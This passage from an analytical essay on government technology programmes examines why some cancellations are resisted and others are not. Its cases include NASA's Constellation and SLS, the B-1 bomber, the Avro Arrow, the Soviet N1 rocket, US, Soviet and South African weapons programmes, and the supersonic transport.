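Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often failing programmes continue, and Congress did stop the supersonic transport in 1971. But the contrast between photovoltaics and the breeder reactor is what we would expect from Olson's argument, and it would be hard to explain if technical merit decided which programmes survived.

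### Constellation: how Congress rebuilt a cancelled rocket programme

Constellation was NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon, a goal George W. Bush set in 2004. Its main parts were two rockets, Ares I and Ares V, and a crew capsule called Orion. In October 2009 a review panel led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, concluded that the plan did not fit NASA's budget and needed about $3 billion more a year.

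The programme's defenders acted before the president did. In December 2009 Congress barred NASA from using its 2010 appropriation to end any part of Constellation, or to start a replacement, until a later appropriations law allowed it. Senator Richard Shelby championed the restriction. The NASA centre developing the Ares rockets was in his state, Alabama. A programme on annual funding normally stops if Congress does nothing, but under this restriction NASA would have to keep Constellation going.

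On 1 February 2010 Barack Obama proposed ending Constellation and paying private companies to carry astronauts to orbit. NASA had already spent about $9 billion on Constellation. Legislators from Alabama, Florida, Texas and Utah objected at once, because their states had NASA centres or rocket contractors. In April Obama offered to keep a simpler version of the Orion capsule as a lifeboat for the International Space Station. In May Neil Armstrong, the first person to walk on the Moon, and Eugene Cernan, the last to leave it, criticised his plan before a Senate committee.

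Congress then wrote its own plan, which became law in October 2010. The law kept Orion as a full spacecraft for journeys beyond Earth orbit. It also ordered NASA to build a heavy rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), by the end of 2016, using existing shuttle and Constellation contracts wherever practicable. Obama got an end to Ares I and funding for private crew flights.

Even then, the condition on NASA's appropriation stayed in force until April 2011, because Congress was funding the government with stopgap laws that carried the condition forward. In January 2011 NASA's inspector general warned that the agency might spend up to $215 million by the end of February on work it would otherwise have cut or scaled back.

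Constellation ended in name, but Lockheed Martin kept building Orion, and many of the rocket contractors moved to the new rocket. This was closer to succession than to termination. It also fits the prediction that an organisation will be restructured when the political wish to end it and the resistance to ending it are both strong.

SLS first flew in November 2022, nearly six years late. By then NASA's Moon programme was called Artemis. In 2025 Donald Trump became the second president to try to end the rocket, when his budget request for 2026 proposed stopping SLS and the Orion capsule after the third Artemis mission. *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report* describes how Congress responded. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, home of NASA's astronaut training centre, led an effort to put $10 billion for NASA into a tax and spending law, including $4.1 billion for SLS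 over four years. In January 2026 the appropriations committees also rejected the plan to end the rocket and capsule.

Space enthusiasts fought the 2026 cuts too. Kiraly (2026), in *You just saved NASA's budget*, credits tens of thousands of them with a near-complete victory, after the House passed the spending bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. Kiraly works for the Planetary Society, which helped to run the campaign, so he has reason to credit it generously. The campaign was chiefly about space science, which faced a 47 per cent cut, whereas SLS already had Cruz's support and several billion dollars.

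The rocket launched the Artemis II crew on their flight around the Moon on 1 April 2026. The White House's request for 2027 would cut NASA's budget to $18.8 billion but give Artemis roughly 10 per cent more (Buntz, *Days after Artemis II, White House seeks 23% NASA cut*, 2026). A Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion for the agency on 12 November (Smith, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*, 2026). Eleven days later, the White House itself asked for extra NASA money in the next stopgap law (Smith, *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR*, 2026).

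The 2027 budget was still unsettled in late November, and The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) predicted that the new Congress would decide it in January. SLS has survived one attempt to replace the programme it came from and one attempt to retire it. But the third Artemis mission has not flown yet, so Congress may have to decide again whether to continue the rocket after that mission.

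### The B-1 bomber: how a programme outlasted the president who cancelled it

The B-1A was a supersonic bomber that Rockwell International was developing to replace the B-52. On 30 June 1977 Jimmy Carter announced that he would not put it into production. He thought that B-52s carrying cruise missiles, which can fly to a target from outside the enemy's air defences, would do the job for less money.

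Congress first backed Carter in close votes, providing no production money for the coming year. But it had already appropriated money for two more aircraft, and under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 Carter needed its consent to cancel that money too. The House refused in December 1977 but agreed in February 1978. Rockwell had suppliers in nearly every state, so these votes show that widely spread contracts do not guarantee a programme's survival.

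But Carter had ended only production. He kept paying for test flights of the prototypes in case the cruise missiles fell short, so Rockwell still had working aircraft and people who knew how to improve them. The Air Force still wanted a new bomber, and in 1980 Congress directed the Pentagon to develop one for service by 1987. Ronald Reagan attacked the cancellation in his presidential campaign that year. In October 1981, nine months after taking office, he announced that the Air Force would buy 100 B-1Bs, a modified version of the cancelled bomber. The first entered service in the mid-1980s.

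It is hard to say how much of this the B-1's defenders achieved. Reagan wanted a much larger military budget, and relations with the Soviet Union had worsened after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979. He might have bought a new bomber without any lobbying, but the test flights made it much easier to choose the B-1. If Carter had closed the whole project in 1977, Reagan would have had to start again from a design on paper, and the team would have moved to other jobs.

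### When the executive does not ask Congress

Constellation and the B-1 were big enough for Congress to vote on by name. Many technology projects are too small for that, and a president can end them much more easily.

The Impoundment Control Act protects the money Congress appropriates, but not necessarily each project it pays for. Suppose Congress appropriates $500 million for vaccine research without saying which vaccines. An agency that refuses to spend the money because it disagrees with the policy is impounding it. But if the agency stops one group of vaccine projects and spends the whole $500 million on another, it has followed Congress's instructions.

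The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) that courts could not review how an agency divides a general appropriation, provided that the money serves the purposes Congress allowed. The Indian Health Service, a federal agency, had ended a programme for disabled Native American children in the south-west and assigned its staff to a national programme funded from the same appropriation. The ruling gave agencies wide freedom to end programmes in this way, but Congress can take that freedom away by naming a programme in the law. It did something similar in January 2026 when, as Kiraly points out, it made the detailed spending instructions for NASA and other science agencies legally binding.

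Agencies can also start dismantling a programme while Congress is still deciding. Kiraly reports that NASA managers had already drawn up plans to end 19 space missions in flight, based on the proposed 2026 cuts, and that more than 4,000 civil servants left under pressure. Congress restored the money, but that does not bring back experienced engineers who have taken other jobs.

#### Vaccine research

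On 5 August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down development of mRNA vaccines at BARDA, its agency for emergency medicines. These vaccines give cells instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department ended some contracts, narrowed others, turned down new proposals and let a few late-stage projects finish. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the vaccines did not protect well against infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and that the department would support other types of vaccine instead.

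Many scientists objected that mRNA vaccines had prevented a great deal of severe illness and were the fastest to adapt to a new virus. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, said the decision wasted money already spent and conceded an important technology to China. Similar strategic arguments had helped to save bombers and rockets. But the decision did not need his committee's approval, and there is no sign that his objection or anyone else's restored the projects.

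Under standard federal contracts, a company has little to gain by suing over a cancellation. The government can stop work for its own convenience, and the contractor can then claim the costs of work done and of shutting down, but not the profit it expected to make on the rest. A successful lawsuit would usually win money rather than restore the project. Vaccine companies also had reason not to antagonise the department that licenses their products.

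#### Science grants

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, began ending grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. Many were for work on diversity or misinformation. Within a few months the NSF had ended well over a thousand grants.

This time, researchers at the University of California who had lost their grants sued as a group. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants. In August she found that the NSF had broken her order by suspending about 300 grants at the university's Los Angeles campus, and the NSF reinstated them.

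Researchers in other cases did less well. That August, in a case about health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated by five votes to four that challenges to ended grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court mostly awards money and rarely orders an agency to resume a project. In September, a judge in Washington declined to restore the NSF grants of another group of plaintiffs.

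The plaintiffs also had limited information about who made the decisions. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages that Democracy Forward, a group that often sues the Trump administration, obtained under freedom of information law. The messages centred on Zachary Terrell, an affiliate of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit. They suggest that Terrell recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress required, and that he used a list from the office of Florida's governor. On 19 May 2025 he wrote that the White House had just sent him a list of misinformation grants to end.

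At a House science committee hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, that the White House was not involved in which proposals received NSF funding. When FedScoop published the messages in October, another Democrat on the committee, George Whitesides, accused Kratsios of trying to mislead Congress. The White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for his own office.

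Before the Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, they could ask questions but, as the minority, could not compel anyone to hand over documents. The Planetary Society expects Lofgren to chair the committee from January, with the power to issue subpoenas. By then, some researchers will have been without their grants for about twenty months.

Congress kept the NSF's total budget for 2026 close to its previous level, at $8.75 billion. That protected the foundation but did not restore individual grants. Spreading the cuts across so many grants had weakened the resistance. Each grant mattered greatly to a few researchers but was too small for a senator to hold up a spending bill over. Few of those researchers could afford a lawsuit alone, so the Californians sued together.

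Breaking up a research centre with hundreds of jobs in one state can provoke resistance in Congress. When the administration announced in December 2025 that it would do this to the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, some Democrats withdrew their support for a large package of spending bills, and the package stalled.

### Is the power of resistance overstated?

The strength of resistance is easy to exaggerate because scholars and journalists are drawn to conflict. Birchall quotes Robert Biller, an early writer on the subject, who thought that to study programmes that had ended was "to study the inconsequential". A programme that closes without a struggle leaves little to write about, while SLS has been the subject of committee hearings for fifteen years.

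Programmes also end fairly often, according to studies that follow them from their creation. Patashnik told Grossmann that in its first ten years a federal programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance each year of being changed or ended, but only about a 1 per cent chance of being ended. The 1 per cent figure suggests that defenders do not always win. Because terminations are a small share of the total, defenders may often turn an ending into a reform, as Constellation's did, although many of the changes were probably never attempts to end anything.

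Counting how many programmes governments end cannot show how powerful defenders are, because governments may never try to end the programmes with the strongest defenders. Suppose a government would like to end 100 programmes. It leaves 60 alone because their supporters look too powerful, tries to end the other 40 and succeeds with 30. Defenders lose in three-quarters of the attempts, even though 70 of the 100 programmes survive. To measure the power of resistance, scholars would need to know which programmes officials wanted to end but left alone, and officials rarely write that down.

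Well-organised defenders sometimes lose an open political fight. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated American railways and trucking for decades, which benefited established trucking firms. Lim describes the coalition against it, which included economists, Republicans opposed to regulation and companies that wanted to enter the trucking business. Those companies also had a concentrated interest, so taxpayers did not have to organise. The coalition succeeded when a budget-cutting Congress took office in 1995.

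SLS now faces similar opponents: private launch companies that want NASA to buy their rockets instead. So far they have not persuaded Congress to end it. They may not need to, because NASA already buys many other launches from them, which gives them less reason to fight the senators who support SLS.

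## Which programmes has one government ended with little effective resistance?

Some governments have ended programmes that had thousands of defenders when nobody with the power to block the cancellation took the defenders' side. Canada ended its Avro Arrow fighter this way in 1959, the United States its biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union its N1 Moon rocket in 1974 and South Africa its nuclear weapons from about 1990. The Space Launch System survived because its defenders could turn to senators who controlled its money. A government's promise to end a programme is not proof that it has done so, since the Soviet government promised to stop its biological weapons work and then secretly expanded it.

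### American biological weapons

The US Army began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. By the late 1960s it could grow the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia in bulk and spray them from aircraft. It did the research at Fort Detrick in Maryland and ran a factory in Arkansas.

Melvin Laird, Richard Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969. The US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* summarises the official papers that followed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, backed the idea, and government departments began a joint study. Laird told his staff to stop using the label "CBW" for both kinds of weapon, because it lumped two programmes together. Separating them made it easier to give up one and keep the other. The Defense Department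 was late with its part, so Kissinger extended the deadline to 5 October. The National Security Council, where the president meets his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, discussed the final 51-page report on 18 November.

The main dissenters were the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services. They wanted to keep an offensive programme as a deterrent and as insurance against Soviet advances. Laird and the State Department were willing to end it. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), a friendly account of Nixon's decision, says the council overwhelmingly agreed that the country did not need these weapons.

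Military services that lose an argument inside the government often seek help from the congressional committees that oversee them. But the Senate Armed Services Committee had already turned against the programme, voting that summer to remove all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. The chiefs objected to ending the programme but therefore could not appeal to anyone with the power to block the decision.

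On 25 November Nixon renounced biological weapons, limited research to defence and supported a British draft treaty to ban them. He kept the country's chemical weapons but promised not to use lethal ones first.

Nixon's announcement left one loophole for toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Officials disagreed about whether toxins counted as biological or chemical weapons. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them. Laird would have allowed toxins that chemists could make without bacteria. Nixon rejected both positions in February 1970 and banned toxin weapons however they were made.

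The decision held, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a book on the American programme. A cancer centre opened at Fort Detrick, which saved some of the jobs, but the Army kept a laboratory there for defensive research. The Nixon Foundation's claim that Nixon stopped all research and turned the site over to the study of cancer is therefore only partly true. Outsiders find defensive research hard to tell from weapons work because it uses many of the same germs. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order.

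Nixon's government justified the decision partly by calling biological weapons unpredictable and of little military use. But Issues in Science and Technology notes that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years. The weapons seem to have worked, so technical failure does not explain why Nixon gave them up. He needed them less because he had nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one.

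### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa's white minority government secretly built six nuclear weapons and made the uranium core and some other parts for a seventh. Officials involved said it never planned to use them in battle. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government would first hint to Western governments that it had the bomb, then announce or test one if they still did not help.

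The programme was small. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, estimates that the programme employed about 300 people in 1989, only half of whom worked directly on weapons. It cost 20 to 25 million rand a year, or $6 million to $7 million at the exchange rate of the mid-1990s. But it was still growing, and Armscor, the state arms company, was just finishing a new laboratory complex that could have built two or three weapons a year.

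Stumpf (1995) gives an insider's account of how South Africa's nuclear weapons programme ended. Waldo Stumpf led the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, which supplied the uranium. He dates the first sign of change to 1985, when P. W. Botha's government limited the arsenal to seven weapons. By the end of 1988 Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from neighbouring Angola, and the threat that had justified the weapons was fading. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons. He approved its report in principle that November and confirmed the dismantlement order in writing on 26 February 1990.

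De Klerk put a committee of senior officials from the Atomic Energy Corporation, Armscor and the armed forces in charge of ending the programme, with Stumpf as chairman. These were the organisations most likely to defend it. They also kept some of their work. The corporation used part of the old weapons plant for a project to enrich uranium for power stations, and a state company took over Armscor's buildings for commercial work, though on a smaller scale than it had hoped.

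There is no record of organised resistance, but resistance would have been hard to organise. The work was top secret, so an engineer who complained to a newspaper would have risked prison. Secrecy continued during the dismantling. Staff moved the uranium at night, and Armscor withdrew the soldiers guarding the road after a local resident demanded to know what was going on. Workers took out walls and broke up a concrete floor to remove traces of uranium, so that the government could plausibly deny that the programme had existed.

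Accounts differ on when the dismantling began. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* dates it to early 1990, but Stumpf wrote that the first weapon was dismantled in July, after his committee drew up safety procedures. His date is more credible because he ran the work. The last of the uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation in September 1991, two months after South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

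Outside pressure did play a part in the disclosure. International inspectors arrived in November 1991 and soon grew suspicious of a large stock of weapon-grade uranium. Details leaked to the press, and the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, accused the government of hiding material. On 24 March 1993, well over a year after the weapons had been dismantled, De Klerk told parliament about them and invited the inspectors to examine the old programme.

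A less flattering explanation is that de Klerk, who was negotiating an end to white rule, did not want an ANC government to inherit the bomb. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* raises this possibility and notes that de Klerk denied it. South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents, and some later said this was to stop a successor rebuilding the weapons. Destroying them would also have helped to hide the programme from inspectors, so it does not establish de Klerk's motive. If fear of the ANC was decisive, the case is a poor guide to what governments do when they expect to stay in power.

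### The Soviet N1 Moon rocket

The N1 was the Soviet rival to the Saturn V, the rocket that took Americans to the Moon. Its first stage had 30 engines that all had to work together. RussianSpaceWeb lists four test launches between February 1969 and November 1972, all of which failed.

The rocket's engineers thought they were getting closer to success. According to NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, the fourth rocket flew for 107 seconds and exploded seven seconds before its first stage was due to shut down. The two groups with the most to lose from a cancellation were divided over the cause. Nikolai Kuznetsov's bureau, which had built the engines, blamed the rest of the rocket, while most of the rocket's designers blamed the engines. Several commissions spent months on the dispute and mostly found against Kuznetsov.

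The N1 also had rivals within the Soviet space industry. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw cosmonaut training, had urged the party leadership for years to scrap it and develop another designer's rocket. The engine designer Valentin Glushko was one of its fiercest critics.

Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting about the rocket in early May 1974. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*, he invited the ministers responsible for rockets and aircraft and the president of the Academy of Sciences, but not Kuznetsov or Vasily Mishin, the chief designer of the Moon programme. Yuri Mozzhorin, who directed a leading rocket institute, later recalled that everyone there supported ending the project, including the two ministers whose factories were building the rocket. He also said he had argued for one more launch because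 the next rocket had better engines. He had opposed closure after the third failure too. His account may flatter him, but he had no obvious reason to invent the ministers' support for ending the project.

A government decree of 21 May replaced Mishin with Glushko, who stopped work on the N1 within weeks. On 24 June he asked Boris Dorofeyev, the rocket's chief engineer, to write the cancellation order for the design bureau. Dorofeyev refused, so Glushko wrote and signed it himself. He did not call a meeting of the council of chief designers, which would normally have discussed such a decision.

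Many people objected. Contractors complained to their ministries and to the government. Communist officers at the launch site met through the night and wrote a protest letter to the leaders of the party's next congress, which was risky for soldiers. They received a lecture on the new direction of the space programme. Andronik Iosifyan, the head of a major contractor, wrote to the party's Central Committee. An acquaintance there telephoned and advised him to withdraw his letter before it got him into trouble.

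None of this changed the decision. The Soviet government had publicly denied that it was trying to land people on the Moon, so the engineers could not ask the public for support. Their own ministers had already agreed to end the attempt, and they had no independent legislature to appeal to.

By 1976 workers had dismantled the remaining rockets, and people at the launch site used some of the pieces as sheds and playground shelters. The project had cost an estimated four billion roubles. Kuznetsov's bureau kept finished engines, and an American company later used some of them on its Antares rocket. Soviet work on very large rockets continued in a different form. Glushko wanted to build a Moon base, but because the leadership saw the American space shuttle as a military threat, it had him develop the Energia rocket and the Buran shuttle instead.

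### The Avro Arrow

The Arrow was a supersonic fighter that Avro Canada developed near Toronto to shoot down Soviet bombers coming over the Arctic. The company showed the first one to the public on 4 October 1957, the day the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Sputnik suggested that the next threat would be missiles, which no fighter could stop.

John Diefenbaker's Conservatives had come to power that June, and in March 1958 they won 208 of the 265 seats in the House of Commons. The Arrow was becoming very expensive, and the government put the price of 100 aircraft at about C$7.8 million each, not counting most of what it had already spent on development. Neither the United States nor Britain would buy any. The air force wanted the Arrow, but the heads of the army and navy feared that it would take money from their own plans.

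In the summer of 1958, George Pearkes, the defence minister, recommended cancelling the Arrow. Other ministers worried about unemployment, and the cabinet put off a final decision. In September Diefenbaker announced that Canada would buy American Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles and review the programme again by the following March. The company and its workers had about five months to change the government's mind, and they lobbied hard.

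Diefenbaker cancelled the Avro Arrow and its engine on 20 February 1959. Avro dismissed about 14,000 people the same day, and its suppliers laid off thousands more. Union leaders protested, the premier of Ontario was furious and the opposition attacked the government in parliament. But the Liberals had had doubts about the Arrow's cost when they were in power, and they mainly criticised how Diefenbaker had handled the cancellation. His majority was large enough that he could ignore them.

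The government had the completed aircraft cut up for scrap within months. More than 30 of Avro's engineers went to work for NASA, and the company closed in 1962. Diefenbaker's successors had nothing left to revive, whereas Jimmy Carter kept the B-1 prototypes flying.

The decision to buy a substitute turned out less well. Canada still needed fighters and took 66 second-hand Voodoos from the United States in 1961. The Bomarcs needed nuclear warheads, and a cabinet dispute over whether to accept them helped bring down Diefenbaker's government in 1963. A substitute can help end a programme if it is convincing when the decision is made, even if it later proves to be a poor one.

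### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Nixon supported the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it at once and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biologist, had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. From about 1973, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Some Soviet officials reportedly thought the Americans were cheating as well.

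The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

For most of this period, the leaders who had signed the treaty wanted the weapons, so there was no attempted cancellation to resist. That began to change under Mikhail Gorbachev. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later described drafting an order for Gorbachev in 1990 that would have ended its weapons work. Alibek wrote that a colleague added a paragraph telling Biopreparat to keep its factories ready for production. If he was right, the programme's defenders could rewrite the order instead of fighting it.

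Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and in April he banned such work by decree. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had spent his career on chemical weapons, in charge of overseeing the ban. That September Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to laboratories. Foreign experts saw several civilian sites, but Russia never let them into its main military ones, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s. Since 2021 the US government has said that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

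Yeltsin's decree probably ended much of the biological weapons work, since many institutes ran out of money and their scientists left. Nobody outside the Russian government can say whether all of the work ended. South Africa had also developed its nuclear weapons in secret and destroyed most of its records, but outsiders could check its claims because it let inspectors visit the old buildings and compare the remaining uranium with the operating records of the plant that had made it. Bacteria leave much less evidence, because a laboratory can destroy its stock in an afternoon and grow another from a single vial.

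### What the quiet cases have in common

Five features might explain why these cancellations met so little effective resistance: the programme was secret, it had few contractors, its military value was doubtful, the government had a substitute, or a few people could take the decision alone.

| Programme | Secret? | Few contractors? | Doubtful military value? | Substitute? | Decision in few hands? |
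|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Disputed | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Yes, once the Senate had turned against it |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1989 | None | Yes |
| N1 Moon rocket | Yes | No | Yes | A new family of rockets | Yes |
| Avro Arrow | No | No | Disputed | Bomarc missiles | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons (continued) | Yes | No | No, in the leaders' view | Nuclear weapons | Yes |

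A government doesn't need secrecy to end a programme, since the Arrow was one of the most famous aircraft in the world and its defenders still lost. Secrecy can help a government that wants to stop by keeping the programme's defenders from finding allies, but it also let Soviet leaders carry on after promising to stop. Because secrecy makes both stopping and continuing easier, it cannot explain why a government chooses to end a programme.

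Governments have also met little effective resistance when ending programmes with many contractors. The Arrow had hundreds of suppliers, and the N1 involved much of the Soviet rocket industry. Small size probably helped in South Africa, where 300 people were easy to move to other work. Canada's much larger workforce had more reason to fight, but the cabinet could cancel the Arrow without the workers' agreement.

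All four programmes seem to have faced doubts about their value before they ended, but so do programmes that survive. The breeder reactor that Linda Cohen studied continued for eight years after it had lost its economic case. Doubts also depend on who is judging the programme. The US Joint Chiefs and the Canadian air force still wanted their weapons, so politicians in both cases had to decide whose judgement to accept.

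South Africa had no substitute for its nuclear weapons and gave them up because the threat had receded. Elsewhere a substitute let leaders claim that they were not leaving the country weaker. A substitute can also divide a programme's defenders, as it did when Glushko took over Mishin's organisation and gave its engineers other rockets to build.

Of the five, a decision in few hands is the best supported. In each of the four endings, the people who wanted to stop the programme either controlled every body whose consent they needed or already had its support. Those who tried to end the V-22 and Constellation did not, and Congress kept the V-22 going and rebuilt much of Constellation under another name. Britain's cabinet, which had the same freedom as Canada's, cancelled the TSR-2 bomber in 1965. The law need not give the decision to one person. In the case of the American biological programme,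 Congress could have voted money for the weapons, but the senators best placed to do so did not want to.

This explanation does not fully account for the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, could have ended that programme more easily than Nixon could end his, but it did not want to and expanded it instead. Even when leaders want to end a programme, they depend on officials to carry out the order. Gorbachev and Yeltsin faced few formal obstacles, but they relied on the people who ran the laboratories to tell them what was happening there.

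### Why nobody knows how common such endings are

Five cases are too few to separate five possible causes, and these were chosen because their outcomes were known. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay draws on a much longer list of technologies that governments delayed, abandoned or never built. The list includes American attempts to control the weather in the Vietnam era, which treaties ended. It also includes a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which the physicist Edward Teller proposed but nobody built.

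Only some of the cases on the list are terminations in the strict sense. The government never built Teller's bomb, so it had no workers to dismiss, and the case is weak evidence about resistance to cancellation. In 1963 the United States put half a billion copper needles into orbit for Project Westford, to bounce radio signals off them, but dropped the idea because communications satellites worked better. The sponsor of Strategic Computing, an American computing programme, moved money to other kinds of computing.

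Maas argues that the list is probably too short, because it can include only documented cases. A government may have considered a technology and dropped it without leaving a public record. In other cases records exist, but nobody looks for them because the technology seems never to have been a serious option.

Secrecy can hide a cancelled programme, or the opposition to its cancellation, from historians. Several of the people who dismantled South Africa's nuclear weapons thought the world would never find out about them. If the inspectors had not noticed the uranium, or if de Klerk had kept silent, histories might now describe the country as one that could have built a bomb and chose not to. The Soviet Union kept the N1 rocket secret for almost two decades, and its designers' objections came to light only when censorship ended and they could publish their memoirs. American satellites had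 spotted the rocket and newspapers had reported on it in 1972, so a historian writing in 1980 could have learned that it existed, but not that anyone had protested when the programme ended.

Missing records can also make restraint look more common than it is. From 1972 until Pasechnik's defection, anyone who counted treaty signatures would have listed the Soviet Union among the countries that had given up biological weapons. Maas includes biological weapons on his list, but only as programmes that were slowed or limited, which is a safer claim.

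Maas thinks certain conditions have helped states to stop alone, but they fit these cases unevenly. None of the four programmes had a profitable use while it was under way, although Avro had hoped to sell the Arrow abroad. Public aversion mattered for American biological weapons, but many Canadians were proud of the Arrow, and the South African and Soviet publics did not know about their governments' programmes.

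The condition that one institution should have strong ownership of the technology needs the most caution. Two agencies shared South Africa's weapons programme, and two ministries and several rival bureaus shared the N1. That division helped Ustinov end the N1, because Glushko was ready to take over from the people who would have fought hardest to keep it. In all four cases, a single authority stood above the institutions doing the work. An institution that controls a technology alone may be easy to instruct, but it may also be the only source of advice on whether to stop.

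A hand-picked list of abandoned programmes cannot show how often governments succeed when they try to end one, because it leaves out the failed attempts. Suppose a researcher finds 40 programmes that governments abandoned. The governments' success rate would be 80 per cent if they had tried to end 50 programmes, but only 10 per cent if they had tried to end 400.

The same problem affects any estimate of how often programmes end quietly. If governments ended 200 programmes, half quietly and half after a public fight, historians might know about 80 of the contested endings but only 10 of the quiet ones, because fights leave more records. They would conclude that 11 per cent of endings were quiet, when the true figure was 50 per cent. The cases in this section were chosen because they ended quietly, so an estimate based on them would be too high.

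Calculating a reliable rate would require a list of programmes drawn up when they began, including the secret ones, as Lewis did for agencies. Nuclear weapons programmes come closest to having such a list, because other governments and international inspectors have strong reasons to find them all. But even for these, Maas could give only a range.

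## Does it take a campaign against a technology to end a programme?

A government can end a programme without any campaign against it. Canada's cabinet cancelled the Avro Arrow although many Canadians were proud of it, and Nixon gave up biological weapons after a review by his own officials. Campaigns matter more when the head of government wants the programme to continue. The US Congress stopped an airliner in 1971 and a nuclear reactor in 1983 after years of campaigning against each, although the president at the time supported the project. Both projects were also late and unlikely to pay for themselves, so the campaigns may not be the only reason Congress stopped them.

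### The American supersonic transport

In June 1963 John F. Kennedy committed the government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France had already begun Concorde, and American officials feared losing the market to them. The Stanford Research Institute had found no economic justification for the programme, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written a few years after the programme ended. Kennedy told Congress that the government might have to redirect or end the work if engineers could not solve the technical problems, if the aircraft would not pay, or if its noise disturbed the public too much.

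The noise was mainly the sonic boom, a shock wave heard as an explosion in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic route. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the programme, tested public tolerance by subjecting Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73 per cent of those polled thought they could learn to live with the booms. Boeing won the contract to build the aircraft with a design whose wings swung back in flight, but the machinery for this was too heavy. The replacement design weighed more than twice Kennedy's target, and its boom would have been far stronger than those in Oklahoma City. "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom," an official told the New York Times.

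Organised opposition to the SST began in March 1967, when the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home in the evenings and at weekends. He recruited some 4,000 members, sent press releases to about 200 newspapers and drew maps showing where people would hear the booms. His handbook on the subject sold more than 100,000 copies.

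For two years the League made no visible difference in Congress. After a Senate vote in 1967, Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state of Washington, said that the SST's leading critic had won nineteen votes and that he himself could have taken half of those if he had needed them. Magnuson and his colleague Henry Jackson chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars, so other senators had reason to oblige them.

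Richard Nixon ordered two reviews of the programme when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials received highly unfavourable reports from its working panels, and a group of outside experts, including the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the programme anyway that September. Congress approved the money by its usual wide margin, although a congressman had already obtained the committee's papers.

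Within months the margin shrank to four votes, when the House approved the next request by 176 to 172. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired the White House's environmental council, testified that exhaust from a large fleet might damage the ozone layer. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the SST for the government, brought its opponents together in the Coalition Against the SST. With two Senate aides, the coalition persuaded fifteen prominent economists to publish statements against the programme. The economists ranged from Milton Friedman, a champion of free markets, to John Kenneth Galbraith, who favoured a larger role for government.

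The coalition also found a way to counter the advantage a programme gains from spending in particular districts. The Transportation Department had sent members of Congress a map of the subcontracts their states could expect. George Eads, an economist at Princeton, drew another map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the SST than they would get back.

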